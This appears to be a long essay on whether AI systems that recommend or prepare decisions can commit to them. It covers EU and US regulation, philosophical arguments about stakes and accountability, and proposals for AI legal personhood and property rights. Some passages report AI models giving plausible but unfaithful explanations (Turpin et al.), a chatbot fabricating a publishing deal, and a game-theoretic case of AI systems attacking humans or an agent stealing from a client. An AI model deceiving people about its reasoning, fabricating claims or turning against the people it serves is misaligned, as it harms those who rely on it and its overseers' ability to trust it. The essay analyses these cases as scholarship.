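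On this reading, a recommendation does not count as preparation even when a person makes the final decision. This meaning of preparation is narrower than the definition given earlier, which would usually include a recommendation. The narrower meaning suits the Act's purpose, because Article 6 classifies systems by the harm they could do, and a recommendation that officials nearly always follow can do as much harm as an automatic decision. The EU Court reasoned similarly when it refused to treat SCHUFA's credit score as a mere preparatory act. Under the Act, however, the classification depends on the purpose the maker intends, so the maker can settle it before anyone uses the system. The drawback is that a recommendation officials overturn half the time gets the same classification as one they never question.

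### California and Colorado

California's test depends on what the person does. The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology have been in force since 1 January 2026, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply with the relevant duties from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

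A large employer is a better example than a lender because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Suppose the employer receives 1,000 job applications. Its software rejects 600, and a recruiter reads the other 400, each with a recommendation from the software. California's rules clearly cover the 600 rejections, but not the decisions on the other 400 applications, provided that the recruiter meets all three conditions. EU law would treat the system as high-risk for all 1,000 applications.

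The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to the European approach. It applied to AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in making one, and it defined a substantial factor as AI output that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. A recommendation to a careful recruiter would usually meet that definition. Colorado postponed the Act in 2025, and lawmakers have been reworking it since, so employers there need to check the current statute. The 2024 wording is useful mainly as another way to define which AI systems a law covers.

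California gives employers a good reason to make human review genuine, because genuine review takes a system outside the rules. But an authority can check this only by finding out what recruiters do, perhaps one recruiter at a time. The European test is easier to apply from a product's documentation, but under it, careful review by recruiters does not change how a system is classified. California's test is also vulnerable to omission, because a recruiter can conscientiously review everything on the screen without knowing that the software left something out.

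### Steering by selection and omission

The EU exemption's assumption that general input has very little effect on the outcome is doubtful when an algorithm chooses the input. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which an algorithm selects the tests that a doctor runs, and the doctor alone estimates the patient's risk. The algorithm optimises only for the accuracy of the doctor's estimates.

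In their example, the patient's true risk depends on three independent test results, measured on the same scale, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor greatly overestimates the importance of test 1, gives test 2 the right weight and slightly overestimates the importance of test 3. Each test the doctor sees increases the average squared error by the square of the gap between the doctor's weight and the true weight. A test the doctor doesn't see increases it by the square of the test's true weight, because the estimate leaves that test out.

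| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

Showing tests 2 and 3 and hiding test 1 gives the lowest total error, 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than showing none (0.14). An algorithm that works entirely in the patient's interest would therefore withhold the most informative test.

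The answer changes if the doctor can learn. Suppose using a test once teaches the doctor its true weight. Showing all three tests then produces a loss of 0.2525 on the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding test 1 produces a loss of 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on each later one, because the doctor never learns how to read it. After three patients, the total loss is 0.2525 if all three tests are shown and 0.2725 if test 1 is hidden. Whoever deploys the algorithm must decide how much later patients count. With these numbers and a long run of patients, the algorithm should show test 1 only if each patient counts for more than 64% as much as the one before. This choice determines which tests the patients get, though it looks like a technical setting and the doctor who signs the diagnosis may not know about it.

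This is a model, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often real systems face the problem. The main analysis also assumes that the algorithm has both the true weights and the doctor's mistaken ones. It does show that selection can change a decision without evaluating the individual, because the algorithm chooses the tests before anyone has seen the patient's results. If a similar algorithm chose which questions caseworkers ask about benefit claims, its maker might describe the output as general input. The better reading of the EU exemption is that the system still would not qualify, because it materially influences the outcome, but the Commission's examples don't directly address this kind of case.

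Noti and colleagues find no formal difference between simplifying a problem for somebody and manipulating them, since in both cases the algorithm adapts to the person's limits by giving less information. The practical difference is whether the doctor knows about the hidden test and can order it anyway. In their model, the doctor may follow the algorithm out of respect for its data processing, or because an insurer pays only for the tests the algorithm selects. Telling the doctor about the hidden test would help in the first situation but might be useless in the second.

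A lender might use the same idea to hide a very old default from loan officers because they overreact to it, and this could well improve their decisions. The lender should still tell officers what kinds of information are left out and let them look it up. Otherwise, officers will have to answer for judgments they made after someone else removed some of the evidence.

Missing options are harder to deal with than missing evidence, because it is easier to ask for a document than to think of an alternative that nobody has mentioned. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the available options are "not a neutral menu awaiting choice". Before anyone chooses, an institution's AI system may already have turned need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. These translations make some futures look realistic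 and leave others out.

Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it to mean facing a large, often irreversible choice and making it one's own rather than drifting into it. According to Ji, people can drift even with many options if a ranked list has already presented one as the sensible choice. One example is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the entry-level work the degree used to lead to.

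Ji's claim that whoever writes the list of options influences the choice is convincing, but the further claim that AI systems weaken people's capacity to choose needs evidence. Parents, careers advisers and bank managers have always influenced what people see as possible, and Ji gives no data showing that AI systems do it more, or with worse effects. In Ji's most striking case, a chatbot convinced a security guard in Guangdong that it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan contract to publish his poems. The problem there was fabrication, which even a perfectly neutral list of options would not have prevented.

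A lender may tell a refused applicant that paying off a credit card would raise their score enough to get the loan. As Ji observes, such advice usually begins after the goal is fixed, so it won't address whether the applicant would be better off not borrowing.

### Recommendation, analysis or objection

If recommendations steer too strongly, an AI system could instead set out the case for and against each option, or argue against whatever the decider prefers, as human advisers sometimes do. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI versions of these roles in an experiment where 140 people each sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics.

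Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's help, and then gave a final answer. The recommender named one category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted words for and against all three categories without choosing one, although it marked two as likely. The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's own answer, even when the underlying model agreed with that answer, and marked one alternative to consider. For each role, some participants had a model that was right on 90% of the items and others had one that was right on 65%. People averaged about 80% on this task on their own. The researchers told participants how accurate their model was.

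With the 90% model, participants who received recommendations gave more correct final answers than those who had the analyser (p < 0.001) or the devil's advocate (p < 0.05). With the 65% model, the analyser group did best, but only its lead over the devil's advocate group was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Ma and colleagues suggest using an analyser when the AI is weak. Their accuracy results fit that advice but don't establish that analysis works better than recommendation.

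The roles also led to different errors. With the weaker model, participants who received recommendations were more likely than either of the other groups to end up wrong on items that the model got wrong. The devil's advocate caused more errors on items that the model got right, probably because it led people to doubt correct answers. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with it, whichever model it used.

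Some of these comparisons rest on very little data. A model that is right on 90% of 20 items is wrong on only two, so each participant who used it could be misled by it at most twice. The measure of "over-reliance" is also questionable. It counts every wrong final answer on an item that the model got wrong, even in the two roles that never revealed the model's answer. Participants who never saw that answer may have made the same mistake without relying on the model. Sorting news items is also an easy task with almost nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to decisions about loans or diagnoses.

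The most useful idea for a designer is to vary the AI system's role from case to case. Ma and colleagues propose that the system could recommend when its confidence is high and offer only analysis when it is low. This would work only if the system's confidence matched its accuracy. People would also soon learn that a missing recommendation means the system is unsure, and a loan officer might start refusing applicants in those cases as a precaution.

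In the EU, giving a hiring system any of these three roles probably won't bring it within the exemption for preparatory tasks. Even the analyser, which doesn't pick a candidate, evaluates the individual case, and the Commission's exempt example does not. Since all three roles probably fall in the same legal category, an employer can choose the one that most improves its recruiters' decisions.

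## Whether committing requires a stake in the outcome

Suppose an AI system gives the loan officer the facts, a recommendation and a drafted letter. Most people would still say that the officer makes the decision, and a common explanation is that the officer has something to lose. If the loan goes bad, the software loses nothing, so it can only advise. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To commit to a decision is to become answerable for it and to bear the consequences if it turns out badly.
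2. Only a being for whom things can go well or badly can bear consequences.
3. Nothing is good or bad for present AI systems.
4. Therefore, present AI systems can prepare decisions but cannot commit to them.

The IBM training page gave no reason for tying authority to accountability. Steps 1 and 2 try to supply one.

"Stake" can mean three things. The officer has an interest in the outcome if a bonus depends on how many loans the lender makes. The officer is exposed to sanction if the credit director can reprimand or dismiss them for a careless decision. And the officer may care how things turn out for the lender or for the applicant who wants the flat. An officer who retires tomorrow may have no bonus to earn and no dismissal to fear, but still worry about refusing the applicant.

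### Punishment

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks in *Killer Robots* who is responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets kills people in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could pick the wrong target, and they have less control over it as it learns from experience. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it out, as with long-range artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its targets, holding the officer responsible would mean blaming them for choices that someone or something else made, which leaves the machine as the remaining candidate for responsibility.

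Sparrow takes holding somebody responsible to mean treating them as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. He imagines a machine that earns wages and spends them on its own projects. An army could dock its pay, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but these acts would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. His test is whether, if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that passed would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

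Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, which complicates his argument. Children make choices in battle that their commanders don't control, but they are not proper objects of punishment because they cannot understand the morality of what they do or connect a punishment with the crime. Yet they can suffer, so a being can have a stake in the outcome and still be unable to answer for its actions. The capacity to suffer is therefore at best one of several conditions for responsibility.

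It is also unclear how much of this applies to loans. Making wrongdoers suffer is only one purpose of punishment. Another is to improve behaviour, which retraining can do for software, as the contributor to Masley's blog pointed out. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) questions how much retraining can achieve, because somebody must first decide what the model should have done, and a model may cause harm even when it has no room to improve. That is a fair point about blame. But when a loan officer refuses the wrong applicant, the credit director doesn't usually want the officer to suffer. The director reverses the refusal and perhaps sends the officer on a course. Retribution is the only purpose of punishment that clearly requires someone who can suffer, and it matters much more for war crimes than for most management decisions.

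### Caring

The philosopher John Haugeland said that "computers don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains his remark by saying that a computer has no sense of self that events could diminish or enlarge, whereas people understand much of what others tell them only because they know what guilt, shame and embarrassment are like.

Haugeland later connected caring with responsibility in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, using scientists as his example. A careful experiment may produce a result that a theory rules out, and he argued that someone who did not give a damn about the conflict could not be a scientist. He called caring about such conflicts ordinary responsibility. A deeper kind is being ready to give up the whole theory if the conflicts persist. A loan officer shows ordinary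 responsibility by investigating a mismatch between a payslip and a bank statement, and the deeper kind by concluding that the lender's entire method of scoring self-employed people is wrong.

This sort of caring is separate from wanting a particular result. Haugeland's scientist wants to get the answer right, whatever it is, and would probably do worse work with a financial stake in one answer.

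Haugeland was "quite confident" that computing machines could not take responsibility. He said a person can refuse to follow a rule on grounds of conscience, but a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. One reply is that a person who refuses is merely following a higher-priority rule of their own. Haugeland called this "absurd, and even vile", but that does not refute it. Language models now decline instructions every day. A defender of Haugeland can say that developers trained them to do so, but parents and schools also train children to refuse things, so the origin of a refusal cannot settle whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

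Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, reached a similar position in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's short account of the book, which has the same title, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that people can program, from choosing, which takes judgement and can draw on emotion. He accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but thought nobody should give them that work. David Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" leaves room for wiser machines, which contradicts his claim in the same passage that computers decide such cases "always and necessarily" on bases that no one should accept.

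Susienka develops the idea for judges and doctors in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision made and communicated by someone who understands what the sentence means for that particular life. An AI system that always reached the same sentence as the judge would not provide this, and neither would a judge who merely reported the system's output. Making the system more accurate would therefore not answer the objection.

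Susienka's argument is about what people owe one another, so it shows at most that software should not make certain decisions, not that it is unable to. It also counts against a human judge who feels nothing by the fortieth sentence of the month, as Susienka would accept. And it relies on duties that doctors and judges already have toward the people they treat or sentence, which a lender may not have toward loan applicants. Susienka's further complaint, that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", goes too far, because a doctor's prognosis also relies on evidence from earlier patients.

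### Incentives

Economists want a stake for a less demanding reason, which is that talk by itself carries no penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model of this in 1982. Suppose a broker knows an applicant's quality, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The lender doesn't know it, but wants the size of the loan, measured on the same scale, to match it. The broker earns commission and wants each loan to be 0.1 larger than the lender's ideal.

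If the lender believed exact reports, the broker would inflate each one slightly, so the lender doesn't believe them. The broker can credibly convey only whether the applicant is below or above 0.3. The lender then sets the loan at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A broker whose applicant is exactly at 0.3 would like a loan of 0.4, which is equally far from the two loans on offer, so the broker has no reason to lie. If the broker wanted loans to be 0.25 larger than the lender does, the broker's reports would convey no information.

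A bond can reduce the broker's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose exaggerating earns the broker an extra £500 and the lender catches one exaggeration in ten. If the broker forfeits a deposit of more than £5,000 when caught, exaggerating no longer pays on average. Gary Becker and George Stigler made a similar proposal in 1974, in which law enforcers would in effect post a bond against corruption and get it back at retirement if they had behaved. A bond also makes a promise more believable. If a builder will lose £50,000 by finishing late, the client can see that the builder has a reason to finish on time.

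A penalty does not have to cause suffering to work. A broker's fear of losing a deposit matters only because it changes what the broker reports, so a program that reliably changed its output in response to a penalty would work just as well.

The model also gives no general reason to prefer advisers with an interest in the outcome. The broker's commission causes the problem, because if the broker and the lender wanted loans of the same size, the broker could report the exact value and the lender could believe it. Advice from a scoring system that earns no commission may be more honest than the broker's, although the company selling the system has interests of its own. Finally, a builder who makes a promise without posting a bond has still made a commitment. The bond helps the client judge how far to rely on it.

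### Judges and officials

Courts require judges to have no stake in the outcome. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor had tried a man for possessing alcohol and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A mayor on a flat salary could still have committed the village to a verdict. So committing to a decision cannot require a stake in its outcome, at least for judges, since having one disqualifies them.

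A defender of the stake argument can answer that judges have another kind of stake, since a higher court may reverse them, colleagues may think less of them, and in bad cases they may lose office. It is sensible to want this exposure to review for anyone who decides about other people, but it can be very weak. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She later learned the truth and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune from damages. He faced no legal penalty, yet he had committed to something, because the operation followed from his signature.

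Less dramatic cases are common. A benefits official who wrongly refuses a claim usually keeps the same salary, and the claimant goes without the money until somebody corrects the mistake.

The defender can weaken the requirement so that the decider need only be capable of bearing consequences. Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that the actor "may" face them. Stump could in principle have lost office, other people could blame him, and he could feel remorse. This repairs step 1 but removes the economists' reason for wanting a stake, because a sanction that nobody ever applies gives an official no reason to take care. The versions based on punishment and caring are unaffected, since they concern what kind of being the decider is.

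Someone can nearly always question a judge's decision and replace it. Software decisions often lack this check, as Weizenbaum foresaw in 1972. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his warning that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. The article traces this concern to present chatbots, and the Blog of the APA (2023) applies it to an automated refusal. The applicant probably cannot get reasons from the computer, may not know whom else to ask, and would achieve nothing by blaming the machine.

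A lender can fix most of that by naming a person who will explain refusals and can reverse them. That person may not have made the original decision, but the applicant can still appeal to them, just as a litigant can appeal to a judge who didn't decide the original case.

### A goal kept until it succeeds or becomes hopeless

Artificial intelligence research has its own definition of commitment, and it mentions no stake. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to formalise Bratman's account of intention as a settled plan. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to bring something about when three conditions hold:

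- It believes that the thing is not yet true.
- It has chosen that the thing will be true later.
- It will not drop this choice before it comes to believe either that the thing is true or that it never can be.

Suppose the lender gives a software agent the goal of obtaining an applicant's missing payslip. The agent writes to the applicant, then to the employer, and keeps trying until it gets the payslip or learns that no copy exists. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed". It would keep asking even after the applicant had withdrawn. A "relativized" commitment depends on a further condition, such as the application still being open, and the agent may drop the goal when that condition fails.

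Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Engineers have used the theory in industrial robotics, according to *Intention is commitment with expectation*, a thesis that revises it. The thesis responds to Munindar Singh, who showed that the original theory has logical inconsistencies and permits some absurd scenarios. Giving the agent a stake in the outcome would not fix these problems, because they are faults in the logic.

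One might reply that persistence is not enough for commitment. Keshet (2026) holds in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a person who intends to keep a promise understands it as something they are committed to, and can later recognise that they kept or broke it. On this view, the payslip agent keeps going but has no point of view from which to see the task as something it has undertaken.

The more useful difference is that a persistent goal is not owed to anybody. The applicant would have a complaint against an officer who promised to get the payslip and forgot, but has none against an agent that drops the task because of a bug. Cohen and Levesque therefore describe commitment as settled intention rather than answerability, and an AI system can already commit in that sense. Step 1 excludes this only because it defines commitment differently.

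### Companies that feel nothing

A company signs contracts, pays fines and loses licences without feeling anything. This is a challenge to step 2, which holds that only a being for whom things can go well or badly can bear consequences. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be fit to be held responsible, and their conditions do not include feeling. The company must face a choice that makes a moral difference, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them.

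A group's position can differ from its members' positions. Suppose a lender's credit committee can approve a business loan only if the borrower's income is steady and the security is sufficient.

| Member | Is the income steady? | Is the security sufficient? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions separately and follows its rule, it approves a loan that two of its three members think it should refuse. The lender has then committed itself to the borrower, and what most members wanted does not by itself explain that commitment.

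The usual reply is that companies have a stake through their people. A fine reduces the shareholders' dividend, a chief executive loses their job over a scandal, and some employees are ashamed. This is true, and it explains why fining companies has any effect. But it also means that whatever commits can be different from the people who feel the consequences. If a company can commit because people bear the consequences, software might be able to commit when people bear the consequences of its decisions.

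The defender then has to explain why the two cases differ, and has a decent answer. Ada, Ben and Cara all looked at the loan, but nobody looked at the applications the lender's software refused. The people who bear the company's losses, or at least somebody acting for them, also have some say in what it does.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could agree in advance to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, in return for the social prestige of a high office. The agreement alone would make the person responsible for the machine's actions. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame a commander for choices the commander didn't control, and Champagne and Tonkens rely on consent to meet that objection. Consent makes the arrangement fairer to the person who agrees to it, but it does much less for a victim who wanted someone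 to have thought about the attack beforehand.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe being accountable as an institutional status, like being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director. An institution creates the position and gives it to those it expects to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. That seems right, but they also claim that it is logically impossible to sanction AI systems, because a sanction cannot affect something that cannot understand, experience or internalise consequences.

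The example of companies makes it doubtful that experience is a requirement. A fine affects a company through its budget and rules, even though the company has no experiences. One engineering manager told Nguyen and colleagues that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail", but the same is true of a company. Their study drew on 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, which is good evidence of what people in the field believe but weak evidence about what is logically possible.

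So step 2 is false if bearing a consequence means losing money, permission or a position, but much more plausible if it means suffering from the consequence. Current institutions generally give AI systems no money or position of their own to lose, though proposals to give them assets or legal standing would change that.

### Whether anything matters to present AI systems

Keshet reaches nearly the same conclusion as the stake argument without mentioning loss. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake like that of a person who takes a shadow for a dog. Keshet puts language models in the same category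 as the thermometer. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then samples one, so two runs on the same question can give different answers without the model having made a choice.

Keshet is right about randomness, since tossing a coin to decide a loan application would not make the coin a decider. The rest of the argument is less secure. A full description of how neurons fire would not mention meaning either, yet people do mean things, so describing a mechanism cannot by itself show that nothing matters to the system that runs on it. Keshet also writes that developers do not use sampling during training, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own outputs and developers adjust it according to how those outputs score. Predicting human text is therefore only part of what shapes the behavior of many current systems, though reinforcement learning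 does not give a model a stake in the outcome.

Rehak (2025) argues more simply in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have no agency because their makers and operators set their purposes from outside, and that any randomness in their output is a design choice. A loan officer's purposes at work come largely from the employer too. But the officer also has a life outside the lender, and a capacity to object that doesn't depend on what the lender wants.

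Other sceptics focus on feeling. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, observes that resentment makes sense toward a person who punches you but not toward a cat that bites you, and holds that computers can never be proper targets for it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the philosopher Carissa Véliz, describes a "moral zombie" that feels no pain. If someone asks it to stop standing on their foot, it moves only because it received an instruction, without understanding why a hurt foot is a reason to move.

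Nobody has a reliable test for feeling in machines, but having a stake in an outcome may not require feeling. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on several leading theories of wellbeing, some existing AI systems can already fare well or badly, possibly without being conscious. If faring well means getting what you want, and wanting means having a state that guides behaviour in the right way, then a system with goals may be able to fare well. Sparrow had already granted that an intelligent robot would probably have internal states that function like desires. He denied that frustrating them would amount to suffering, and much of the disagreement is about whether having a stake requires the capacity to suffer.

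*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly divides the literature on moral agency. Accommodating views hold that a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent, while sceptical views hold that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the sceptical claim more carefully, saying that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation and concern for others.

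Step 3 may well be true, but nobody has established it. A lender that relies on it when deciding who may approve a loan makes an administrative rule depend on an unsolved problem in the philosophy of mind.

### Competence as the test

James Moor thought that people should decide what to delegate to computers by looking at results. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) first separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but an election gives only one person at a time the power to make them. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and it can still be making the decision even though they are using it.

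Whether computers should make decisions depends first on their competence, which Moor considered an empirical matter. A good record is enough to show competence when the standards are clear. Someone who routinely picks winning horses, for example, doesn't have to explain how. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable.

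Weizenbaum treated computers as outsiders to human life, and Moor replied that a well-informed outsider can be competent. A computer that never has an infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor considered more than competence. He thought it could be right to use a less competent computer to spare people dangerous or tedious work, and wrong to let even a competent one make choices that people enjoy making. He rejected the rule that humans must always be able to override a computer, because if computers drove more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, the rule would lead to more deaths. The only decisions he thought computers should never make were those about our basic goals and values, since we would have no further standard for judging the result.

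Deborah Johnson replied in 2025, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, that no one can keep values out of computer decisions in this way. The lender's software supports her view, because a program that searches for the most profitable cut-off score has to weigh making bad loans against rejecting good applicants. If it counts only the lender's profit, it gives the applicant's loss a weight of zero. Moor could answer that a person chose that weight, but this answer works only if someone chose it knowingly.

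Moor recognised that competence cannot fully replace a stake in the outcome. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote, and he accepted that computers are neither legally nor morally responsible for their decisions. He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how the computer was shown to be competent and why it should decide instead of a person.

Moor also warned against claims that a computer has made a decision when it hasn't. In his example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, but the computer only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. People chose to cut the jobs and to use seniority as the criterion. Asking whether the computer had a stake in the layoff would overlook the people who made those choices.

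### The stake that each kind of commitment needs

The stake argument works for at most one of the three kinds of commitment, the duty to answer to others.

| Kind of commitment | Interest in the outcome | Exposure to sanction | Caring how things turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation that is hard to undo | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Settled intention | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary for keeping a goal, though Haugeland would require it for taking responsibility |
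| Duty to answer to others | Unnecessary, and disqualifying for a judge | Necessary, at least as liability to review and consequences | Necessary for moral blame on most sceptical views, but not for institutional accountability |

Software that can pay out loans does more than advise, even if it has no stake in the outcome, so the lender has to control what the software can do.

Being answerable to others takes more than caring about the outcome. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom commitments are social statuses. People keep track of what each of them has committed to, and hold one another to it. On this view, an actor can have commitments only if others can question it or hold it to them. A company can have commitments even if it cares very little about the outcome.

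For the loan officer, the useful stake is therefore exposure to review by someone who can see the file, ask for reasons and act on a bad answer. A bonus for each approved loan would also be a stake, but it would make the officer's decisions worse. Caring about getting the decision right is harder to arrange, but it leads an officer to query a score when nobody is checking. The scoring software cannot currently hold the officer's position because neither the lender's rules nor the courts recognize it as accountable to anyone, and this would be true even if something mattered to it.

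## Whether an AI system could be given a stake

A legislature could give the lender's software something to lose, and there are several proposals for how to do it.

Suppose the software confuses an applicant with somebody of the same name and refuses the loan, and the applicant loses a £3,000 deposit on a flat. Four questions help in judging any sanction for that mistake:

- Reach: does the sanction fall on the thing that decided? By the time a court hears the case, the lender may have copied, retrained or replaced the software.
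- Conduct: would the sanction improve later decisions?
- Compensation: does the applicant get the £3,000?
- Account: can the system explain the refusal to somebody who can question the explanation?

### Legal personality with assets

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, sue and be sued, which already includes companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the next year. The Commission never proposed it, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed it too.

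The lender might register its software as a legal person and pay £50,000 into an account in the software's name. If the applicant sued the software and won, the court would take £3,000 from the account. Registration helps with reach, because the legal person stays the same however often the lender retrains the model, just as a company survives a complete change of staff.

The money could run out quickly, though, because one fault can affect many people. If a fault cost 40 applicants £3,000 each, their claims would total £120,000, and the account would cover about 42% of that.

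Seizing the money would not by itself improve the software's decisions. When a company pays damages, its managers see the loss and may change something. A scoring model's output doesn't depend on its bank balance unless somebody builds that connection, and the lender has the reason to build it, because it supplied the £50,000. The lender therefore has the stake, up to the amount it chose to put in.

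Naming the software as defendant would not give the court an explanation either. A language model can answer questions about a refusal, but its answers may misstate the cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. A court would still need the lender's engineers and records to establish why the application was refused.

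### Agents with no owner

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for imposing sanctions on AI agents that nobody owns. An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue.

The proposal is modeled on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners avoid liability through foreign shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. A court might similarly seize an ownerless agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

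Leibo and colleagues don't think this requires settling whether the agent is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so a legislature could make an agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote. The agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic address, so people could find it and hold it to its obligations.

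In this case the stake would not belong to an operator. Seizing the agent's funds could also stop it from running, since it has to pay for its servers. But unlike a ship, which can be in only one harbour, the agent may have a copy running in another country with its own money. The threat of seizure would change the agent's conduct only if the agent plans ahead and needs to keep running to achieve its goals. The victim would receive only what is in the account, which may be nothing.

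The comparison with ships is also weaker when there is no owner, because arresting a ship works mostly by threatening the owner's property. Shipowners usually come forward and provide security to get their ship back.

### Rights to own and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) propose letting AI systems own property so that the systems have something to lose from conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future systems that pursue their own long-term goals, some of which people don't share. Each side would then have reason to fear the other. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma that the paper describes. The humans' payoff is listed first.

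| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies can. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and an attack would end the trade. If future trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both hold back, each side gets 7 from peace and 5 from attacking a peaceful partner, so peace becomes stable. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

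The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI agent earns and keeps £1,000 a month and has a chance to steal £20,000 from a client, after which nobody would trade with it. Ignoring interest, the agent earns more by staying honest only if it expects to trade for more than 20 further months. If its operator will replace it in six months, it has only £6,000 to lose. The proposal therefore needs to limit the operator's freedom to replace the agent. It also needs to limit the operator's access to the agent's earnings, because if the operator can take them, the stake is the operator's again.

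Owning property would not give the lender's scoring model a stake, because the model has no goals that money could serve. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about much more capable systems and is more convincing for them.

### Insurance and bonds

A government could require insurance or a deposit before anyone runs an AI system that makes important decisions. The system would not need legal personality or property of its own. For example, in Great Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself.

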